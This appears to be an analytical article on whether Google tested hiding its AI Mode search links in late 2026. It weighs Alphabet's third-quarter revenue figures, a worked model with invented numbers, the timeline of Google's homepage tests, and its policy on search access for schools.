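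Hohnhold and colleagues usually ran their tests for about three months. If Google began hiding AI Mode links around October 30, it would have had no three-month result until late January 2027, so it can't have based its November homepage changes on one. Incognito sessions would also be nearly useless for studying habits because their cookies don't last, so if that was Google's aim, it is less likely to have targeted incognito users in particular.

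### What the timing proves

The first screenshot appeared the morning after Alphabet's shares fell, so if Google started the test in response, it did so in less than a day. That is possible, since hiding a button is a small change and Google built its testing system for speed. A careful study takes longer to set up. Before the news test, Google showed both groups the same page for four and a half months to check that the groups were comparable.

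Even a test about revenue need not have been a reaction to the fall in the share price. Google's managers must have seen the advertising figures before presenting them to investors, so low revenue could just as easily have prompted a test in September.

The timing could also easily be a coincidence. Google's 2023 total averages 46 live experiments a day, so some test involving AI features was probably under way on the day the shares fell. After the fall, far more people had a reason to notice a missing AI Mode button and post a picture of it. The timing is slight evidence that Google was reacting to the fall, and a single screenshot of the missing button dated before October 28 would remove most of that evidence.

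### Causes other than a removal test

A fault on Google's side could also hide the links. Several links might depend on one check of whether AI Mode is available to the user, and the page might omit them all if that check failed. This would explain why Search Engine Watch and Gabe each lost more than one link. But a small test is more likely, because a fault would have to recur over two weeks and still affect so few people that reporters couldn't find it.

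Eligibility rules could also explain the missing button. Google limits AI Mode to listed countries and languages, and it estimates a signed-out user's location partly from the internet address. Search marketers often look at foreign results through a VPN, which makes a connection appear to come from somewhere else. If an incognito window appeared to be in a country without AI Mode, the button would be missing. But none of the reports mentions a VPN, and people who check search results for a living would probably have thought of this explanation.

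Google's *“AI Mode” in Search Labs* told users of an experimental version of AI Mode to sign in and turn off incognito, and Google could have been testing a similar rule for the general version. Google has tested changes for signed-out users before. 9to5Google's *Google Search AI Overviews now show up when you’re not signed in* reported that Google had confirmed a trial of AI Overviews for signed-out people in the United States, including those in incognito windows.

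Finally, Raleigh may have seen a draft of a new homepage. Google had confirmed a limited test of a different layout in August and was rolling out a redesign by November 20, so it was probably still testing layouts in between, and one of them may have had no AI Mode button in the search box. That would explain Raleigh's screenshot, but not why the tab and the "Ask anything" box were missing from Gabe's results page.

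## What Google disclosed about AI Mode's revenue

Schindler made his remark about AI Mode's lower earnings on the October 28 call, in answer to an analyst who asked why search revenue was growing more slowly while the number of searches was rising. He also said he felt "very good" about AI Mode's course, and Rijo likewise described its earnings as lower "for now".

Schindler's answer is the main reason to suspect that Google hid the AI Mode button to protect its advertising income. If AI Mode earns less per search, Google might earn more by sending people back to ordinary search. That depends on how much less AI Mode earns and on what people do when they can't find it, and Google hasn't published data on either.

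### Slower growth in search revenue

Search revenue growth fell from 17% to 12%, the second slowdown in a row, as Southern (2026) noted in *Google Says Lower AI Mode Monetization Weighed On Search Growth*. It had been 19% in the first quarter, according to Pichai (2026) in *Q1 2026 earnings call*.

Google's search revenue in the third quarter was $63.35 billion, though a figure of $63.25 billion also circulated. Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026) takes the higher figure from Alphabet's earnings report, and the company's other advertising figures are consistent with it. Google's total advertising revenue was $82.012 billion, according to 凤凰网's *Alphabet发布2026年第三季度财报* (2026). YouTube ads accounted for $11.2 billion of this and ads on partner sites for $7.45 billion, according to Abu-Fadel's *Alphabet shares fall 12.6% as AI Mode monetization trails traditional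 search* (2026). That leaves about $63.36 billion for search. Rounding could change this result by about $0.05 billion, too little to reach $63.25 billion.

Search revenue barely changed from the second quarter to the third, although it was 12% higher than a year earlier. It was already $63.3 billion in the second quarter, according to *Alphabet（GOOGL）2026年Q3決算【3階建て米国株シリーズ第5回決算】* (2026), from the Japanese investment blog Lounge Toritaro. The growth rates imply that it rose by about 4.5% between the same two quarters of 2025. If it had kept growing at 17% year over year, Google would have earned roughly $2.8 billion more from search in the third quarter.

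### Fewer new clicks, steady prices

Alphabet's quarterly filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission shows that paid clicks, the ad clicks that advertisers pay for, rose 8% in the third quarter and 11% over the first nine months of the year, as Rijo (2026) reported in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*. The nine-month figure implies growth of about 12% or 13% in the first half. The average price of a click rose 4% in both the third quarter and the nine-month period.

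Multiplying 1.08 by 1.04 gives 1.12, which matches the 12% growth in revenue. The slowdown therefore came almost entirely from clicks.

Of the reasons Schindler gave, AI Mode fits the pattern better than exchange rates or weaker demand from advertisers. If people ask more of their questions on a page with fewer ads, searches can rise quickly while ad clicks rise slowly. Exchange rates change the dollar value of a click but not the number of clicks. Weaker demand could leave fewer ads for people to click on, but it would normally lower prices first, since advertisers bid against one another.

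But explanations other than AI Mode also fit. AI Overviews might satisfy people before they reach an ad, although the browser-extension experiment by Agarwal and Sen found no such effect. Alphabet's count of paid clicks also covers Gmail, Google Maps and the Google Play app store, so weaker growth in any of those would look the same in the filing.

### The missing numbers

Google did not disclose how much less it earns from a search in AI Mode. Schindler's answer would be accurate whether the gap was 10% or 70%.

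Pichai also didn't say how much searches grew, though he called the growth the strongest in five years. Without that figure, nobody outside Google can tell whether average revenue per search rose or fell. It would have fallen by nearly 3% if searches grew 15%, but risen by nearly 2% if they grew 10%.

How much of the slowdown AI Mode could have caused depends on how much less an AI Mode search earns than an ordinary one. The $2.8 billion shortfall is about 4.3% of what search would have earned at the earlier growth rate. If an AI Mode search earns 60% as much as an ordinary one, an extra 11% of all Google searches would have had to move from the ordinary results page to AI Mode to explain the whole shortfall. If it earns 90% as much, the extra share would have to be 43%, which is hard to believe. Abu-Fadel is right to warn that the results don't show that AI Mode alone held growth to 12%.

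Google has also not said when it expects to close the gap. Forrester (2026) was more pessimistic than Schindler, arguing in *Google Search Queries Hit A 5-Year High, And Search Revenue Didn’t Follow* that all but one of Google's reasons for the slowdown were temporary. The exception is presumably AI Mode, since exchange rates and advertisers' budgets fluctuate.

Google has some grounds for optimism about AI Mode's revenue. In October 2025 it told investors that searches with AI Overviews earned about as much as those without, while its tests of ads in AI Mode were still at an early stage, according to the transcript in Statementdog's *Google (GOOG) 2025 Q3 法說會逐字稿*. But Google has to build an ad business in AI Mode, whereas with AI Overviews it had to preserve an existing one, because they share a page with the usual ads.

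### How AI Mode carries ads

Google puts ads below or inside AI Mode's written answers and labels them sponsored. An ordinary results page for running shoes can have a row of product pictures at the top, several text ads above the links and more at the bottom. A written answer has room for fewer ads before it becomes hard to read. Someone who has read a comparison of four shoes may also feel less need to click on anything.

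Longer questions could raise or lower the price of an ad click. A person who asks for a trail shoe under $120 for flat feet has told Google a lot about what they want, and a shop that sells one should be willing to pay well for the click. But Google sells its ad space by auction, and an advertiser generally pays only enough to beat the next bidder. Hundreds of shops might bid on "running shoes" but only a handful on the longer question, which may lower the price.

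Google's remedy is to match ads to the meaning of a question, so advertisers don't have to predict its exact wording. The ads it introduced in AI Mode in 2025 came from campaigns that allowed this broad matching. An advertiser that bids only on a fixed list of phrases would therefore miss many AI Mode searches. Abu-Fadel reported that about one in five AI Mode queries involves voice, images or documents. A photograph of a worn-out shoe, for example, doesn't contain a phrase to bid on.

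The ad formats are also new. Advertisers have years of records showing how often a click from an ordinary search leads to a sale, but much less data for AI Mode, so they may bid cautiously until they know what its clicks are worth.

Some AI Mode searches earn nothing because they come from countries where Google doesn't yet sell ads in AI Mode. The extension of ads to 10 more countries, which Rijo reported, should narrow the average gap even if the ads in the United States don't improve. In the United States, Google is also introducing ads in follow-up questions, known in the industry as multi-turn ads. A user who first asks about flat feet and then adds "under $120, and I mostly run on trails" could see an ad after the second question as well as the first.

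The expansion of AI Mode ads to ten new markets is moderate evidence that Google isn't about to abandon AI Mode, since it would then have little reason to start selling these ads in more countries. The evidence isn't stronger because Google almost certainly planned the expansion before the share fall, and adding countries is cheap when the advertisers already have campaigns running.

### Whether hiding AI Mode would raise revenue

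A simple formula shows when hiding AI Mode would pay. Let r be the revenue from an AI Mode search as a fraction of the revenue from an ordinary one. Let s be the share of lost AI Mode searches that come back as ordinary searches. If N is the number of lost searches and p is the revenue from an ordinary search, then:

change in revenue = N × p × (s − r)

Hiding AI Mode raises revenue only if s is greater than r. After the call, all the attention went to the gap in revenue per search, which gives only one of these two numbers.

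The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose an ordinary search earns 10 cents and an AI Mode search earns 6 cents, so r is 0.6. A hundred AI Mode searches then earn $6. If Google hides the AI Mode button and 80 of those searches return as ordinary searches, it earns $8, which is $2 more. If only 50 return, it earns $5, which is $1 less than if it had kept the button.

The formula leaves out several things that could reverse either result, as the following table shows for the same hundred searches.

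| Invented case | With AI Mode | Without AI Mode | Better for Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 searches return | $6.00 | $8.00 | Hide it |
| 50 searches return | $6.00 | $5.00 | Keep it |
| 80 return, but earn only 7 cents each | $6.00 | $5.60 | Keep it |
| 80 return, and AI Mode shows ads in follow-up questions | $9.00 | $8.00 | Keep it |
| 50 return, after the cost of producing answers | $4.50 | $4.75 | Hide it |
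| 80 return, but 3% of the users' other searches go to rivals | $6.00 | $5.00 | Keep it |

The third possibility is that people take different questions to AI Mode than to ordinary search. Someone who wants to understand how a mortgage works is worth less to advertisers than someone comparing lenders, whichever page they use. If AI Mode attracts more questions of the first kind, part of the revenue gap comes from the questions, and that part would remain if people asked them on the ordinary results page. Google's comparison of averages can't separate the effect of the questions from the effect of AI Mode itself.

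The new ads in follow-up questions weaken the case for removing AI Mode. Suppose each of the hundred searches begins a conversation with one follow-up. If Google shows no ads after the follow-up, the conversation earns 6 cents. If it adds an ad there worth 3 cents on average, the conversation earns 9 cents, and hiding AI Mode no longer increases revenue even when 80 people return and make one ordinary search each.

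But a person who loses AI Mode may need several ordinary searches to replace one conversation. If 50 people return and make two searches each, s is 1 and Google earns $10. Revenue would rise because users had to do more work, which is a poor basis for a permanent change.

Costs favour removal. Google has to run a large AI model to write a long answer, while an ordinary results page needs less computing even if it includes an AI Overview. The table assumes 1.5 cents for an AI Mode answer and half a cent for an ordinary search. If a and b are those two costs as fractions of p, hiding AI Mode raises profit when:

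s × (1 − b) > r − a

With these values, the break-even point drops from 0.6 to about 0.47. At s = 0.5, Google would lose revenue but make slightly more profit. Google could benefit from using its chips less, even though it has already paid for many of them, because it could probably rent out much of the spare capacity. Its cloud business more than doubled its revenue in a year.

The last case is the riskiest. A person who can't find AI Mode may open a rival chatbot and later take other questions there. Suppose the people who made those hundred AI Mode searches also made 1,000 ordinary ones, worth $100. Hiding AI Mode gains $2 when 80 of the hundred return, so losing 2% of the ordinary searches would cancel the gain. Google lost 0.77% of its daily search users in the test that removed news publishers from European results. AI Mode could matter more or less to people than news does, but a similar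 loss would wipe out over a third of the gain. Search still brings in half of Alphabet's revenue, so Google has a lot to lose by misjudging this.

The best argument for the revenue explanation is Schindler's statement that AI Mode contributed to slower revenue growth. Taken literally, it implies that s was high enough for removing AI Mode to raise revenue, at least in the short run. AI Mode can hold revenue down only by replacing ordinary searches that would have earned more. If people would not otherwise have made any of their AI Mode searches, those searches would add to revenue, however little each one earned.

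However, the analyst had asked about the difference between growth in searches and growth in revenue. Schindler may only have meant that AI Mode adds many searches that earn little. That would explain the difference even if AI Mode increased total revenue, in which case Google would lose revenue by hiding AI Mode. According to Abu-Fadel, Google argues publicly that AI is expanding how people use Search, not just replacing their old queries.

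Google would need an experiment to find out which is true, so the revenue gap is a good reason to hide AI Mode from a small group of users, but a much weaker reason to hide it from everyone before seeing the results.

### Whether Google would single out incognito users

Search ads depend less on tracking than many other online ads do, which makes Steele's suggestion that Google might withhold AI Mode from people it can't track less plausible than it sounds. A news site that shows a reader an ad for shoes usually relies on information about the reader, since an article about an election doesn't indicate that anyone wants shoes. A search query suggests what the person wants, and even in an incognito window Google also knows their approximate location, language, device type and the time of day.

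Tracking still helps advertisers, because it lets them bid more for people who have visited their websites before and connect a click with a later purchase. Many advertisers now let Google's software set their bids, and the software uses this information to predict who will buy. Google has much less of this information for an incognito window, but a shop can often still link a purchase to a click made a few minutes earlier.

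An incognito search therefore probably earns Google somewhat less than a search outside incognito mode, but that alone gives Google no reason to withhold AI Mode. Suppose a search without tracking earns 70% as much, both in AI Mode and in ordinary search. An ordinary search would then earn 7 cents instead of 10, and an AI Mode search would earn 4.2 cents instead of 6. The ratio is still 0.6, so hiding AI Mode would still raise revenue only if more than 60% of AI Mode searches returned to ordinary search.

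The explanation works only if the loss of tracking hurts AI Mode's ads more than ordinary ads. It might, because AI Mode relies on automated campaigns that use a lot of data about users. But people also ask AI Mode longer questions, and when someone has typed out a budget, a foot shape and a kind of terrain, their browsing history is less necessary for targeting ads. It isn't obvious which effect is stronger.

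Costs give the idea a little more support. An AI answer costs the same to produce for an incognito user, but that user brings in less revenue, so the cost takes up a larger share of it. With the invented costs above, the break-even point falls from about 0.47 to 0.42. That difference might matter to Google if it were already close to withdrawing AI Mode and deciding where to start, but it is too small to explain why Google would treat incognito users separately.

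## What Google changed before and after the sightings

Google's changes to Search are better evidence of its plans than its revenue figures, which explain why it might want to hide AI Mode. For about a year and a half before Raleigh's screenshot, Google had been testing and adding ways to reach AI Mode. Almost three weeks after the screenshot, it began giving desktop users worldwide a homepage with more AI features. Six days later, it redesigned the AI Mode button that had disappeared for Raleigh.

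### New entry points, 2025 to 2026

Most of the dates below are those of the first reports, so Google may have started some of the changes earlier.

| Date | Change | Test or release | Confirmed by Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| May or June 2025 | AI Mode button on the homepage | Test, later released | Unclear |
| December 1, 2025 | Direct path from an AI Overview into AI Mode on phones | Test | Unclear |
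| April 23, 2026 | Shortcuts into AI Mode on Chrome's new-tab page | Test | Not known |
| May 2026 | Search box that takes longer questions and suggests wording with AI | Release | Yes |
| August 10, 2026 | Three AI buttons on the homepage in place of "Google Search" | Test | Yes |
| August 28, 2026 | Longer AI Overviews with the "Ask anything" box already open | Test | Not at the time |
| September 18, 2026 | AI Mode button in the search bar on the results page | Test | Not known |
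| October 14, 2026 | Sidebar of past AI searches on the results page | Test | Not at the time |
| November 19, 2026 | The same sidebar on the desktop homepage, with the three AI buttons | Release | Yes, for the sidebar |
| November 25, 2026 | AI Mode button that switches between AI Mode and ordinary search | Release | Not known |

Sources disagree about when the AI Mode button first reached the homepage. Rijo gives June 11, 2025 as the start of a test inside the search box. Slashdot's *Google Is Putting AI Chats Right On the Homepage* (2026) links the button to a story from May 20, 2025, when Google was opening AI Mode to everyone in the United States. The dates may refer to different buttons, because Google also tried an AI Mode button in place of "I'm Feeling Lucky", as Mehta noted.

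Many people in the search trade came to expect AI Mode to become Google's default. In September 2025 Logan Kilpatrick of Google DeepMind posted that it would. Two days later he wrote that he hadn't meant AI Mode was replacing the main search page, according to Rijo. In April 2026 Glenn Gabe, who later posted the third set of screenshots, noticed shortcuts to AI Mode on Chrome's new-tab page. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Chrome Tab Transforming To Gemini With Deep Search & Create Images* (2026) quoted him calling them part of "the roadmap to AI Mode as the default". This helps explain why he was so surprised in November to find a results page with no AI Mode tab.

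In late August, longer AI Overviews pushed the ordinary links well down the page. Schwartz (2026) called this a test in *Google Testing Making AI Overviews Into AI Mode Responses*, though he could reproduce it, and wrote that he had asked Google for comment.

In September Google was also varying the AI Mode button. On September 15 a user, Dwayne Cubbins, complained that it had replaced the normal search button on the results page, so he had to press Enter to run an ordinary search. Schwartz couldn't reproduce this at first but did later that week, as he wrote in *Google Search Bar Testing AI Mode Button Inside Search Results Page* (2026). Even then, the button appeared for only some queries, and he could still search normally when it was there. He suspected Google was testing several versions.

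Google was already experimenting with the AI Mode button in the search bar six weeks before Alphabet's shares fell. Another test of that button at the end of October would have continued that work, so the share fall is less likely to have prompted it.

All the changes in the table add a way into AI Mode or make an existing one easier to find. Rijo wrote that Google had tested its entry points "in both directions", and the table probably undercounts removals because fewer people notice them.

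### The August homepage test

The August homepage test is the most useful comparison for the missing button, because reporters followed it from the first sighting to a worldwide release.

On August 10, Search Engine Watch reported a Google homepage without the "Google Search" button. Buttons labeled "Create images", "Ask about files" and "Brainstorm" sat below the search box. According to The Next Web's *Google is testing a homepage without a Search button*, Search Engine Watch saw this layout in Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity's Comet browser, but only while signed out. Signing in removed the new buttons, and signing out again restored them. The AI Mode button stayed inside the search box throughout, and "Brainstorm" also led to AI Mode, according to TechSpot's *Google is testing a new homepage that buries the search button*.

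Google may have been testing more than one version. Most reports said "I'm Feeling Lucky" remained, but Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Home Page Create Images, Ask About Files & Brainstorm Buttons* (2026) said the new buttons replaced it too, and that Marie Haynes had seen more options under the search box. Android Authority's reporter tried different browsers and VPN locations, signed in and signed out, and got the old homepage every time.

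Stein confirmed the test on X, calling it "a small test on desktop" meant to help people find new things to do with Search. *Google confirms testing new buttons on home page* (Schwartz, 2026) reported the confirmation by the evening of August 10, but TechSpot wrote on August 11 that Google had not commented on the new page. A report that Google hasn't commented can be out of date within hours, so similar statements in November call for some caution.

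A simpler explanation for the incognito windows is that Google may have limited its autumn test to signed-out users, as it seems to have done in August. Raleigh would then have lost the AI Mode button in incognito and kept it in his signed-in windows.

Steele suggested that Google might be withholding AI Mode from people it can't track. In August, however, Google chose signed-out visitors for a test that gave them more AI features. The Next Web thought the choice looked deliberate, since Google knows least about these visitors and they are the most likely to be trying another service. Google might instead prefer to try unfamiliar layouts on people without accounts. Either way, a test on signed-out users doesn't imply that Google wants to keep AI from them.

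### From test to release

On November 19, 101 days after the first reports of the test, Stein announced "a collapsible sidebar" for the desktop homepage worldwide. The sidebar lists a user's recent AI searches and lets the user resume one. For example, someone who had asked AI Mode about shoes for flat feet could return a week later and add a budget. Mehta reported the next day that the new homepage also had the three AI buttons and that Google was phasing out "Google Search". The buttons' functions had previously been in a menu that opened from a plus sign beside the search box.

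| | August test | November release |
|---|---|---|
| "Google Search" button | Gone | Google is phasing it out |
| Buttons below the search box | Create images, Ask about files, Brainstorm | Image generation, file upload, Brainstorm |
| "I'm Feeling Lucky" | Still there in most reports | Still there |
| AI Mode button | Still there | Still there |
| Sidebar of past AI searches | Not reported | Added |
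| Who saw it | Some signed-out desktop users | Desktop users worldwide, as the rollout reached them |
| Result of pressing Enter | Ordinary results page | Ordinary results page |

The buttons match closely, but the sidebar seems to have come from a different test. In October, a user named Damien Andell posted a screenshot showing the sidebar on the ordinary results page. In *Google Testing AI Mode Left Sidebar On Main Google Search Results Page*, Schwartz (2026) wrote that he couldn't reproduce it on October 14, guessed that it was a test, and said it would bring AI Mode a step closer to becoming the default. He later recalled in *Google Officially Rolls Out Collapsible Sidebar On Search* (2026) that he was seeing the sidebar himself by October 30.

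Schwartz posted on X about the extra link to AI Mode roughly four hours before Raleigh posted his screenshot of a homepage without the usual link, according to the posts' timestamps. Google was therefore showing the two search professionals different pages on the same morning. Schwartz's page alone would have suggested that Google was pressing ahead with AI Mode the day after the share fall.

Stein said the release was a response to people bringing Google more questions that "aren't just one and done". He said that in testing, the sidebar "made a big difference" in helping people make progress and keep exploring the web. He gave no figures, and neither outcome is a measure of revenue. Schwartz disliked the design but thought it might lead people to search more in both AI Mode and ordinary search.

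Mehta took Stein's remark about testing to refer to the August redesign, but Stein was writing about the sidebar, which does not appear in any of the August reports. Stein did not mention the "Google Search" button in his post, so Google has explained the sidebar but not why it is dropping the button.

Removing that button probably won't send many people to AI Mode by accident. Stein said in August that most people just press Enter, and Mehta reported that Enter still opens the ordinary results page, with its ads. The release gives AI Mode more room on the homepage without making it the default, so Google can promote it at little risk to its main source of income. This is good evidence that Google wants more people to use AI Mode, but weaker evidence that it no longer worries about how much AI Mode earns.

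It also shows that a small test can lead to a worldwide release. In August, most reporters could reasonably have dismissed the new buttons as one of Google's thousands of experiments, and Android Authority couldn't find them. A little over three months later, Google was releasing them worldwide. The same could in principle happen to a homepage without the AI Mode button, but this is a single case, and it's a useful comparison only because it ended in a release.

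### A button that switches both ways

Google changed the AI Mode button around November 25. Clicking it on the homepage turns the page into AI Mode's interface, with a sidebar and suggested questions, and clicking it again brings back ordinary search. Schwartz (2026), in *Google Search AI Mode Toggle Seems Pivot Like*, compared the new button with Pivot Search, which Yahoo had announced earlier that month. He described the change as a rollout but quoted no statement from Google.

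The switch makes AI Mode easier to enter and leave. Someone who clicks the button out of curiosity can now return to ordinary search without going back a page or typing in Google's address. That could help Google's advertising income, because someone who wants to buy shoes can get back to the page with the shoe ads in one click. It could also make people more willing to try AI Mode. Google hasn't said which effect it intended.

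Google was still working on the AI Mode button nearly four weeks after Raleigh reported it missing. Google would have had little reason to build a new function into the button if it had already decided to remove it, though companies sometimes redesign features that they later drop.

### Search in schools

On November 3, the day Schwartz first wrote about Raleigh's screenshot, news organisations separately began reporting that Google would cut off Search for students at schools that reject its AI tools. If those reports were correct, Google was refusing to offer schools a Search without AI, which is what some people thought it was testing.

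Google's notice supports the main point, though it is about default settings. *Google will cut off search access for students at schools that reject*, an Associated Press story (Ortutay, 2026), quotes Google's head of education, Chris Phillips, as writing that the services would stay off until "school administrators explicitly turn them on". This applies to Search, the Gemini chatbot and two related tools on student accounts from kindergarten to the end of secondary school. A school that does nothing will therefore lose Search, whatever its view of AI.

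The headlines are right about schools that want no generative AI at all, because a school that turns Search on will get AI with it. The Next Web reported in August that Google offered no way to disable the AI features without blocking Search. Common Sense Media, a child-safety organisation that rated those features an "Unacceptable Risk", also found that neither parents nor administrators could turn them off. Spider's Web's *Google szantażuje szkoły* (2026), drawing on Google's comments to The New York Times, attributed this to the close integration of search and AI. It added that the policy covers the United States.

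Ortutay wrote that opting out of the AI tools would also mean losing Search, as did McNeal (2026) in *Google is making it harder for schools to say no to AI*. That may not be true for a school that objects only to the Gemini chatbot. Ross (2026), in *How Will Google's New AI Search Policy Affect Schools?*, wrote that districts can control the services individually, which suggests that such a school could turn on Search and leave Gemini off. McNeal reported that the change would take effect next year, and schools will need Google to settle this before then.

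Administrators could already block Search. Google's help page for organisations, *Turn Search and Assistant on or off for users*, explains how to switch the service off for everyone. Google plans to change the default setting, partly because of complaints that it had switched Gemini on for many students in August.

The plan also drew complaints. Lina Khan, a former chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, accused Google of using its search monopoly "to coerce schools into adopting AI". CBS News' *Google to end search access for schools that block its AI tools* (2026) named New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, among the critics. *Google Faces Backlash Over AI Restrictions In Schools* (Michelle, 2026) reported that Google was still facing criticism on November 30.

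Schools would be the obvious customers for a Search without AI. Many have asked for one, and Google got a week of bad press for not providing it. If Google had been preparing one in early November, it would probably have told schools. The fact that it didn't is fairly strong evidence against a general retreat from AI in Search. It is weaker evidence against a plan to hide the AI Mode button, since that would leave AI Overviews in place.

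### A wide release and a small test

Google's November changes don't rule out a test that hid AI Mode. Google could give the new homepage to 99% of desktop users and hide every entry point from the other 1%, and reports of both would be accurate. It might even have more reason to run such a test during a redesign, because the AI Mode button may be unnecessary once the homepage has a sidebar and a "Brainstorm" button that lead to AI Mode. The switching button suggests that Google decided to keep the AI Mode button, but it doesn't show whether Google ever tested removing it.

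The timing of the release also limits what can be inferred from it. Google had been testing the buttons since August and the sidebar since mid-October, so it had probably settled much of the design before its shares fell. But it then had three weeks in which it could easily have postponed the release, while investors complained about AI Mode's revenue, and it went ahead. That decision carries more weight than the extension of AI Mode ads to ten more countries, which Google made within days of the fall and had less time to reconsider.

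If Google did conclude from a test that hiding AI Mode benefits it, it would probably hide the links from more people before removing them for everyone. Hiding them from 10% of users instead of 1%, for example, would give about ten times as many people the chance to notice. No new sighting is known after Gabe's on November 13, although Schwartz and others were watching the homepage closely enough to report the sidebar and the switching button. The lack of sightings is consistent with a test that ended or stayed small, and it makes it unlikely that Google was gradually withdrawing AI Mode during the second half of November.
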